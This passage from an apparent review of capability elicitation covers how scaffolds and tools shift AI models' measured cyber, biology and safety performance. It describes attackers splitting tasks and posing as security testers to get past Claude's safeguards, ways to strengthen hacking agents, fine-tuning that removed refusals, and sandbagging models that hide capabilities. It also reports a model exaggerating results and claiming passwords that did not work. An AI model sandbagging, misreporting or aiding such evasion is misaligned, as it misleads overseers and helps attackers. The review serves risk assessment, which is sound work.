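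This 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as the division of labour. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the planner-actor-rater scaffold and the plan-first scaffold, which writes a plan before a fresh call carries it out, had the same search tool and text editor. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 86% with the simpler plan-first one. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and 85%.

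The size of Opus's gap also depends on how failed attempts are counted. An error in Anthropic's service made some attempts fail, mostly in the two scaffolds with planners. Counting these attempts as wrong gives a gap of 14 points, and leaving them out gives 28. Leaving them out would exaggerate the gap if the error affected harder questions more often. When Starace kept only the questions on which every combination had at least one attempt without the error, the gap stayed close to 14 points. An assessor can conclude that the combined choice of scaffold and tools matters on such questions, but not that the loop alone adds 28 points.

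In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models. They mostly compared the leaderboard's general scaffold with one made for a particular benchmark. In the strongest cases, on CORE-Bench, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others', and two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order with both scaffolds.

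Gundlach and colleagues also compared how much scaffolds and language models each help predict scores. They began with a statistical model that predicted scores, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the predictions more than adding the language model's did. This result depends on which scaffolds were on the leaderboard, and most of the specialist ones ran on a single benchmark.

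The paper acknowledges that the gains are relative to one general scaffold and would look larger against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely. The analysis is therefore better evidence that the effect can be large than of how large it would be on another task. The cost result matters to an assessor who has assumed that only a well-funded group could afford to misuse the model.

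### Comparisons that found little or no gain

Comparisons between good general-purpose scaffolds usually find much smaller differences in success. In a February 2026 test, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds by the length of tasks they could complete. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeated the comparison on random samples drawn from its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of these samples, which is about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference could be due to chance.

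These percentages show the direction of the difference but not its size. Still, they make it unlikely that METR greatly underestimated the two models by not using the commercial products. METR's tasks allow no human help, so the test can't show what a person working with Claude Code would achieve.

Liu and Han provide the most informative comparison of software scaffolds because they used many tasks and repeated their runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. On a spreadsheet benchmark run with one model, the three scaffolds scored within 2 points of one another.

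Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when its response reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, almost all of them in failure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. A simple scaffold is therefore a reasonable substitute for popular coding products on average, but an assessor who uses only one scaffold can miss a problem specific to the model under test.

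Other studies have also found that changing the scaffold helps some models and hurts others. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model family's scaffold with Inspect, an open-source testing framework, on 570 cases with three runs each. A DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its family's scaffold than in Inspect, and a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower. For three other families, the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

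*PostTrainBench* (2026) tested how well agents could do one research task, training other language models. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. OpenAI's models in Codex and Google's models in Gemini CLI had a clearer advantage over the same models in OpenCode.

An average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Arjmandi compared the companies' own scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from several providers. Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. The 95% intervals were wide (−10.0 to +7.5 for Anthropic's and −4.4 to +6.9 for OpenAI's), so neither result shows that the scaffolds are equivalent.

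With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from existing code collections and 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so the difference needs to be confirmed on new tasks. If it holds, the average is of little use to an assessor, who needs the figure for the kind of task that could cause harm.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds by running two models once in each on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests work on the command line. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was near statistical significance. Token use varied far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

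The token counts may not be comparable. Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A model's input grows with every action and result, so 750 seems too low, and Goose may have left repeated text out of its count. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting probably contributed to the gap.

Arjmandi found an accounting error of this kind in an earlier version of *Harness or Model?*, where the software had counted stored input twice for one scaffold. Arjmandi corrected the estimates of how much deepagents cost per solved task, relative to the companies' own scaffolds, from 2.6 times to between 1.3 and 1.6 times in one comparison, and from 1.8 times to 1.2 times in the other. Liu and Han applied the same price list to every scaffold and found that costs differed by under 10% to a factor of about four, depending on the model.

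### Why the results disagree

The starting point explains the largest differences in how much a scaffold adds. In Li and colleagues' data, adding instructions to OpenClaw raised success rates by 39 to 63 points, but when the companies' own scaffolds had the same instructions, their success rates were within 6 points of OpenClaw's. Without the instructions, GPT-5.4 reached 30% in Codex but 1% in OpenClaw, because Codex came with more usable tool definitions. Most of the gain thus came from information the model had lacked, which any reasonable scaffold could supply.

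The comparisons also use different kinds of scaffold. METR, Liu and Han, and Vats and Golev compared general scaffolds built around the same basic loop. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a general scaffold with specialist ones. Someone with a particular harmful purpose could also build a specialist scaffold, and could gain more from it than the small differences found among coding products.

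But specialist scaffolds are also the most likely to be overfitted. If developers adjusted the prompts after reading failures on the test tasks, the measured gain includes corrections that would not help on other tasks. Assessors most need a comparison between a carefully built specialist scaffold and a good general one on new tasks from the same field. METR's GPT-4 experiment came close by using unfamiliar tasks, but its models are old and its tasks covered many fields.

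The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divided the variation in results among models, scaffolds, the interaction between them and chance. On tasks that required an agent to remember information from earlier sessions, the scaffold alone accounted for 25% of the variation, and the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. This is unsurprising, since the scaffold provides the memory. On planning tasks, which the agents rarely completed, chance accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

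Studies can appear to contradict each other because they explain variation in different outcomes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) analyzed whether agents solved each of 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed scores on whole benchmarks, after allowing for cost. This removes the variation between individual tasks, so models and scaffolds explain larger shares of what remains.

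Even 0.3% of the variance is not negligible, because it can correspond to a 5.5-percentage-point difference in success rate between two scaffolds. If agents solve half of all tasks, the outcome on one task has a variance of 0.25. If the two scaffolds are equally common, each is 0.0275 from the average success rate, and 0.0275² / 0.25 is about 0.003. By the same calculation, two models that explain 2.7% differ by about 16 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, most differences between scaffolds were small, but the model Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

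A scaffold's success rate and its cost are also separate measures. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold, and reports that spending more did not reliably raise scores and that the same model could cost several times more in one scaffold than in another. Two scaffolds with equal success rates can therefore pose different risks if one lets an attacker make ten times as many attempts for the same money.

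Finally, headlines tend to give the largest gap in a study, and the largest of many noisy gaps is usually an overestimate. A study with few tasks and many combinations will almost always contain a large gap somewhere. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but chance variation in a single run was about 13 points.

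An assessor can use these results to judge a completed test. If the test gave the model poor tools or no instructions for using them, a better scaffold could raise the score by tens of points. If it used a sound general scaffold with the right tools, switching to another will probably change the success rate by less than 5 points on average, although gaps of 8 to 14 points occur for particular models. Running part of the test with a second scaffold can reveal such a gap. All these comparisons used scaffolds that already existed, so they are evidence about testing shortfall but not about later gain.

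### Scaffolds and measured safety

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safety test measures how it behaves, for example whether it gives biased answers or takes a harmful action. Scaffolds can change the results of both. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total.

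A ReAct scaffold and one with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point difference that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options, so those calls answered an open-ended question.

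Changing the form of a question has large effects on safety scores even without a scaffold. When Gringras removed the answer options from otherwise identical questions, scores rose by 4.8 points for avoiding bias and 19.6 points for avoiding sycophancy. The two forms also needed different scoring methods, so these increases do not show that the models became safer. If a model's safety score changes in a scaffold, an assessor should check whether the question or the scoring changed too.

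The averages also leave out differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras's tests consist of questions that a model can answer without tools, whereas Li and colleagues measured harmful actions, which a model must first be able to carry out. On 24 tasks in their simulated office, agents could, for example, send confidential files to outsiders or delete protected emails. In OpenClaw, the six models did something unsafe in 0% to 4% of attempts without the added skill documents and general rules, and in 7% to 23% with them. One model reached 33% in another scaffold.

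The initial rates of unsafe actions were low because the models could do almost nothing, not because they were cautious. They completed the tasks safely in at most 2% of attempts. Where Li and colleagues tested the additions separately, skill documents tended to raise the rate of unsafe actions and the general rules reduced it. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's scaffold, the rate was 48% with skill documents alone and 33% when the general rules were added. An assessor should therefore report how often an agent finishes a task safely as well as how often it causes harm, and repeat the safety test whenever a scaffold gives the model new abilities.

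## Gains in cyber attack and biology tasks

The comparisons so far mostly used programming, office work and general questions, but a risk assessment deals with tasks such as breaking into a network or making a pathogen. Many researchers have now tested the same model in different scaffolds on cyber attack tasks. Their results resemble those for ordinary software, with an extra gain where an attacker can retry. Very few public tests in biology and chemistry separate the effect of tools from the effect of the model.

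### Five ways to improve an attacking agent

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker with little computing power and no outside help could improve an agent. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a mid-sized model with public weights, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges, where the agent has to break a small program or a cipher to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded.

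They tried five methods:

- **Repeated attempts.** The agent starts the challenge again from the beginning until it finds the flag.
- **More rounds.** The agent can take more actions within one attempt.
- **Prompt refinement.** After a failed attempt, the model reads the record and rewrites the instructions for the next one.
- **Self-training.** The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs.
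- **Workflow refinement.** The model proposes changes to the scaffold, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on practice challenges.

Only self-training changes the weights, so only its gains fall outside elicitation headroom.

The main test used 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a competition for high-school students. Another 54 served as practice material. The original agent solved 58% of the test challenges with one attempt of up to 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues then allowed each method 8 hours on an H100, a chip for running large models, at a cost of less than $36. Prompt refinement did best, with a gain of more than 40% over the baseline. If this gain is relative, the success rate rose above 81%, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds.

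Much of that gain comes from having more attempts, because the baseline is a single attempt and the budget allows up to 15 with refined prompts. But refining the prompt also worked better than repeating it unchanged, even though the same budget allows up to 33 repeated attempts. A test that only repeats the same prompt can therefore underestimate an attacker who learns from failures.

An attacker who gets only one real attempt has fewer options. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 rounds helped, but raising it further did not. Self-training on 33 successful runs improved results on challenges the model had not seen, and took 7.1 of the 8 hours. Training for twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. Workflow refinement also produced better scaffolds, but each round of refinement took about two hours and the results fluctuated widely. Wei and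 colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for targets that allow retries and targets that do not.

The 40% figure should not be applied to other models. It comes from testing one model, which was far from the strongest even in 2025, on a set of easy challenges so small that each is worth almost three percentage points. More attempts and more rounds also raised scores on two harder sets, but the fixed-budget comparison covers only the high-school set. A model that solves nearly all such challenges on the first try has little left to gain on them. However, Wei and colleagues excluded help that real attackers have, such as web access and a person who reads the logs and fixes the prompt.

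### Earlier results on security challenges

The largest gain in security testing came from giving a model tools for the first time. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Glazunov and Brand of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave language models a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, and let them try each task several times. On a benchmark from Meta, the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 for one type of memory flaw and from 0.24 to 0.76 for a harder type. The earlier scores were low because the models had to answer without running anything, just as the models in the simulated office described earlier lacked the means to act.

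The project's successor moved on to real software. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that Google's researchers used this kind of set-up to find a memory flaw in the database program SQLite that extensive automated testing had missed.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 95% of the InterCode CTF hacking benchmark with only a simple scaffold: a ReAct loop, a planning step, ordinary tools and several attempts. Earlier papers had reported 29% and 72%, but they used different models, so the scaffold accounts for only part of the difference.

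Palisade then invited outsiders to do the elicitation by opening two live hacking competitions to anyone's agent, with $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov report the results in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025). One competition had about 400 teams and the other about 8,000. In both, the best agents outperformed most human teams, and they could reliably solve challenges that take a typical human participant up to an hour. An assessor can use the same method to find out what other people's scaffolds would add, for much less than most in-house testing costs.

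Gains are smaller once every scaffold has the basic tools. On a set of university-level challenges, a scaffold that divided the work among three agents solved 19.0%, compared with 13.5% for an earlier scaffold, a gain of 5.5 percentage points, or 0.41 in log-odds. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes the gain to how the agents divide the context.

### Searching real software for flaws

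Competition challenges have become too easy for the strongest models, and recent studies use real programs instead. Galea Curmi and Wilde varied the scaffold for four models that searched a production program whose flaws were not public. One version had a minimal prompt. Another had a detailed prompt with categories of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third added a map of the code showing which functions call one another and where outside data can flow. The table gives the number of confirmed security flaws, averaged over two runs.

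| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that, compared with the minimal prompt, the version with the map raised severity-weighted findings by 86% for Gemma, the smallest model, but by only 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest. They conclude that such context helps weaker models most.

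The middle column complicates this conclusion. The detailed prompt alone more than doubled GLM's findings, and adding the map removed most of that gain. Only Gemma did better with the map than without it. GLM also cost $71 per run with the detailed prompt and $13 with the minimal one, so some of its improvement may come from doing more work. The exact percentages are uncertain because each version had only two runs, and runs of the same model differed by up to a third.

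GPT-5.5's gain was small even though it had many flaws left to find. Across 24 combinations of model and software, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 flaws, and GPT-5.5 found about a third of them in an average run with the detailed prompt. The best combination found only 60% in two runs, and 14% of the flaws were each found by only one model. Someone who runs several models can therefore find more flaws than a test of any one of them suggests.

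Other comparisons hold the scaffold fixed and change the model. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold with the same prompt. Opus found 14 flaws that Sonnet missed, and missed two that Sonnet found. In another scaffold, two models examined identical lists of suspicious code, and one found 37 of the 56 flaws while the other found one.

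A scaffold can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In the same study, a ready-made security-review command had built-in instructions that restricted the kinds of flaw to report. Replacing those instructions raised the number of flaws found from 83 to 93 out of 105 and cut the cost by 37%. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, constructed a file that six scaffolds discarded before its code reached their models, and five of those scaffolds gave no notice. An assessor who relies on such a product should check the logs to confirm that the model read the relevant code.

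### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic restricted access to selected partners. Security companies soon disputed how much of this success came from the model rather than the system around it. If the system matters most, someone could get similar results from models that are already public, and the risk assessments of those models would have greatly underestimated what they can do.

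Anthropic's best evidence that the gains came from the model rather than the scaffold is that the scaffold was simple and Anthropic had used it with earlier models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude Code runs on an isolated computer and receives a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a flaw. The model first ranks the program's files by how likely they are to contain one, separate agents start from different files, and a final agent checks the reports.

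The difference was greatest in turning known flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 did this for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never took full control of any.

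Results from ExploitBench, an external benchmark, are similar. The benchmark starts from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview took full control of the system in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former security tester. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's makers checked the results and transcripts.

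The case for the system comes mainly from AISLE, a company that sells AI software for finding and fixing flaws. Its founder, Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort gave eight small or cheap models the single function that contained Mythos Preview's best-known discovery, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found the flaw. One of the eight also worked out the whole of a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

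Picking out the right function removes most of the search, and the OpenBSD prompt even pointed to the arithmetic behind the flaw. The perfect score on FreeBSD is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that calls everything flawed would have found the original flaw too. When Fort later showed six models a repaired version of the function, three reported a flaw in every run, and only one was right every time.

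Fort's follow-up experiment, reported in *System Over Model*, is better evidence. The scanner sends every file of a program to a cheap model, which writes a short briefing, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Six models, each given the entire FreeBSD file, found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly passed the repaired version in 17 of 18. One small model, GPT-OSS-20b, had raised a false alarm on the repaired function in all three runs when used alone. In the scanner, it raised none in three runs but missed the real flaw once.

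Fort then used OpenAI's smallest model to scan the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. The scan produced hundreds of reports. Reviewing the 30 to 40 most promising ones, with help from people and stronger coding assistants, revealed several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of these by the time Fort published the results. The scans and experiments together cost less than $100 in model use. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

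Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, tested whether public models could find the same flaws without a system to narrow the search. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts on the complete OpenBSD file with a simple prompt, and none gave a fully correct account of the flaw. When given only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 gave a fully correct account once and a mostly correct one in the other seven attempts.

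A third security company got a very different result from the same model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a scaffold, built on OpenCode, in which the model plans how to divide a file. A separate agent then examines each part and can look up the rest of the code. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in a cryptography library every time, but had only partial success on two others.

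In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, ran a more controlled test, using the same prompts, tools and grading for three models. Each model received the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview and had three attempts at each flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded, five of them with GPT-5.5. The study lists one of the other models as Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so the result provides no evidence about Opus 4.7.

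The table sets out the attempts on the OpenBSD flaw.

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function and a hint | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6 explained it fully in 1 of 8 attempts |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No full explanation in 40 attempts by 5 models |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, at most 20 rounds | 0 of 9 attempts by 3 models |
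| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model divided into parts | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| Carlini and colleagues | The whole project, about 1,000 runs | Mythos Preview found it |

The results for Opus 4.6 are the best evidence in this dispute that a scaffold can reveal a capability that a simple test misses. With the whole file, Opus 4.6 went from no successes in eight attempts to three in three. The comparison is not exact because the two companies used different prompts and graders. GPT-5.4's failures in Vidoc's scaffold show that success also depends on the model.

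None of these tests repeats what Anthropic did from start to finish. In all but Fort's full scan, someone had already chosen the right file or function. The budgets differ too. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost almost $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The replications also stopped at finding flaws. Fort asked models how they would attack FreeBSD, and some proposed plausible approaches, but nobody tested those approaches.

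Counts of real discoveries do not settle the dispute either. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms had confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 they checked, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The share may be lower for the rest if the firms checked the most promising reports first. In Firefox, 271 of the 423 security fixes in April 2026 came from Mythos Preview.

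Mythos found only one flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. In a comment on the essay about Mythos, Fort says that AISLE's system afterwards found six more. AISLE also notes that FreeBSD credited it and Anthropic with three security advisories each in the same release cycle. AISLE had spent about a year building its system, so its record is better evidence of what specialists can achieve with public models than of what an amateur could do in a weekend.

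In August 2026, Semgrep tested how well AI models find one kind of flaw, in which a program lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that the share of known flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. Across models in Semgrep's standard set-up, the share ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%, a factor of 5.7. The two effects were about the same size, although Semgrep concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model.

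Mythos Preview found 13.9% of those flaws, fewer than most of the other models. The low score can't be attributed to the model alone, because the model was available only in Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method.

Every company in the dispute has a commercial interest in its own answer, but their results are compatible if finding a flaw and building an attack are separate tasks. A good system lets cheap models find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, at least the easier ones. For building working attacks, the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the system around it, because Anthropic's earlier models rarely succeeded in the same scaffold and nobody has published a system that closes the gap. An assessor should expect better scaffolding to raise a score for finding flaws considerably,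 especially if the original test used whole files and a simple prompt. If a model scores low at building attacks, the assessor should test that task separately with a better scaffold.

### An espionage campaign built around Claude Code

Real attackers have already built their own scaffolds. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them.

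The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. It divided each operation into small tasks, connected the model to widely available security tools, and carried results from one stage to the next. The attackers told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Since each task looked harmless on its own, the framework also helped them get past the model's safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. An attacker can test a password by trying it, but it is harder to verify automatically whether a stolen document is valuable.

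Several security experts doubted the account. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers and confirm the story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other critics noted that few of the break-ins had succeeded, that attackers had automated the same standard tools for years, and that the story advertised Anthropic's product.

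These doubts apply most to the 80% to 90% figure, because it is unclear how Anthropic counted the work. It is easier to accept that the framework existed, since it needed only a public product and existing tools. The case does not show how much the framework helped, because there is no similar operation without it for comparison. It does give assessors evidence that a capable group will write its own scaffold for a released model, and that dividing a task into parts can both increase capability and weaken safeguards.

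### Biology and chemistry

UK AISI has published one of the few tests in which a model uses biological tools. The model must design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. To do this, it has to identify the DNA sequences it needs, retrieve them from online databases, and join them correctly in a file. UK AISI gave the models web search and bioinformatics software. In an easier version, it also told them which database entries to fetch.

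By late 2025, models could find the sequences even when the instructions didn't name them or say where to look. They still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. UK AISI estimates that AI could shorten this work from weeks to days, mainly by retrieving information, combining it from several sources, and using specialised tools.

These tests compare successive models that all had tools, so they can't show how much the tools add to any one model. A tool that finds the pieces may add little to the final result if the model can't assemble them, so assessors need to test the complete task as well as each step.

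*Biomni* (2025), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, makes the comparison for ordinary biomedical research. They connected a language model to many biological software tools and databases, and tested it on tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases and choosing candidate genes. The average gain was about 400% over the model alone, but only about 43% over an agent that could write and run code but lacked these specialised tools. These are averages of relative gains, so tasks on which the model alone scored close to zero can account for most of the first figure. Still, the results suggest that general coding tools provide much of the benefit, as they did in security tests.

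It is uncertain whether these gains carry over to making a biological weapon. Much of the difficulty may be in the laboratory work, which allows few retries and gives no quick sign of success. Repeated attempts, which help so much in cyber attack, should therefore help less there. They could still help with designs and written plans.

Studies with people come closer to measuring the risk, but they usually test access to a model and leave out the effect of tools. In a UK AISI study, non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. The comparison does not show whether a database or a better scaffold would have raised the figure further.

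Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard design that could answer this. They define harmful capability uplift as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

Uplift (U) is people's success rate with the AI divided by their success rate without it. People without the AI can still use ordinary resources such as web search, and a further test measures the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the conditions most likely to raise uplift, including tools, scaffolds and run-time compute. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the AI, 20% with it, and 30% with the same AI and a set of laboratory databases. Adding the databases raises U from 2 to 3. If nobody succeeds without the AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given people a new ability.

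Such studies are scarce for several reasons. Researchers must use safe tasks in place of harmful ones, and results on the safe tasks may poorly predict results on the harmful ones. Large studies take months, and developers release newer models in the meantime. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked control groups or used incompatible methods. Adding a group with tools would require still more participants.

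UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and developers often publish only short summaries of their own tests. A detailed comparison of tools would be especially sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose which ones to add. An assessor without access to confidential results should therefore treat the effect of tools on biological risk as unmeasured, and should not take the lack of published gains as evidence that the gains are small.

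## Testing a model hard enough before release

The more effort assessors put into elicitation before release, the smaller the testing shortfall. How much effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model.

### Whom the testers stand in for

Josh Clymer sets out a standard in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The developer has a team try to get the most dangerous performance they can out of the model. If the team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model, its best result is an upper limit on what those people could achieve. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, because there are probably fewer than 100 of them and most would be less skilled than the contractors.

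The argument compares the labour and skills of two groups, so an assessor has to know who is on the testing team and what resources it had. UK AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. If the task is to judge whether a laboratory plan would work, fifty good programmers are a poor substitute for one trained virologist. The assessor also has to know how long the team had, since it may have two weeks with a model that attackers can study for years.

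Clymer applies the argument only to a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. The argument fails if methods keep improving, because no team can do the work of "the entirety of the ML research community". Clymer proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the tests at intervals, treating the deployment as fixed between tests. Each time, the testers can use any scaffolds others have published, so they stay ahead of lone attackers who read the same papers.

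Repeating the tests helps only if the developer can act on a bad result. It can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once the weights are public.

### A version that does not refuse

Refusals can hide almost all of a model's ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss before OpenAI published its weights. The ordinary version scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded compliance and also made it better at biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

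A model could also underperform without refusing. Clymer discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on dangerous tasks to appear safe. *The Elicitation Game* imitates this problem by training models to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, then tests ways to recover the capability without the password. Fine-tuning was the most effective. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it both helped somewhat, but altering the model's internal activity did not work.

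Fine-tuning on tasks similar to the test is therefore a useful check, though Clymer points out two ways it can fail. A model might sandbag only on the few most important tasks, and the training set may include none of them. Human demonstrations may also teach a model a method that doesn't suit it, since agents can work differently from people. On one set of research tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

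Testers should report fine-tuning results separately from scaffolding results. The fine-tuned model's score is directly relevant if users will be able to fine-tune the model. If they won't, the score still gives some idea of what the model might do with better prompts and tools.

### Scaffolds, tools and practice tasks

Under METR's (2024) example guidelines for elicitation, the scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR expects developers to have better scaffolds than this. A developer with several versions of the model or scaffold should run them all and use the best result, or justify running only some.

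The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, so testers should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure its performance on another. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration by hand and, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final tasks during tuning. With a small benchmark, this split makes the final score imprecise. If 25 of 100 tasks are kept for the final test, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Writing more tasks would be better than accepting so wide a range.

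UK AISI published its own protocol in July 2025. Researchers first establish a baseline and run a small pilot study. They then fix major failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that could plausibly help. They also record what did not work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

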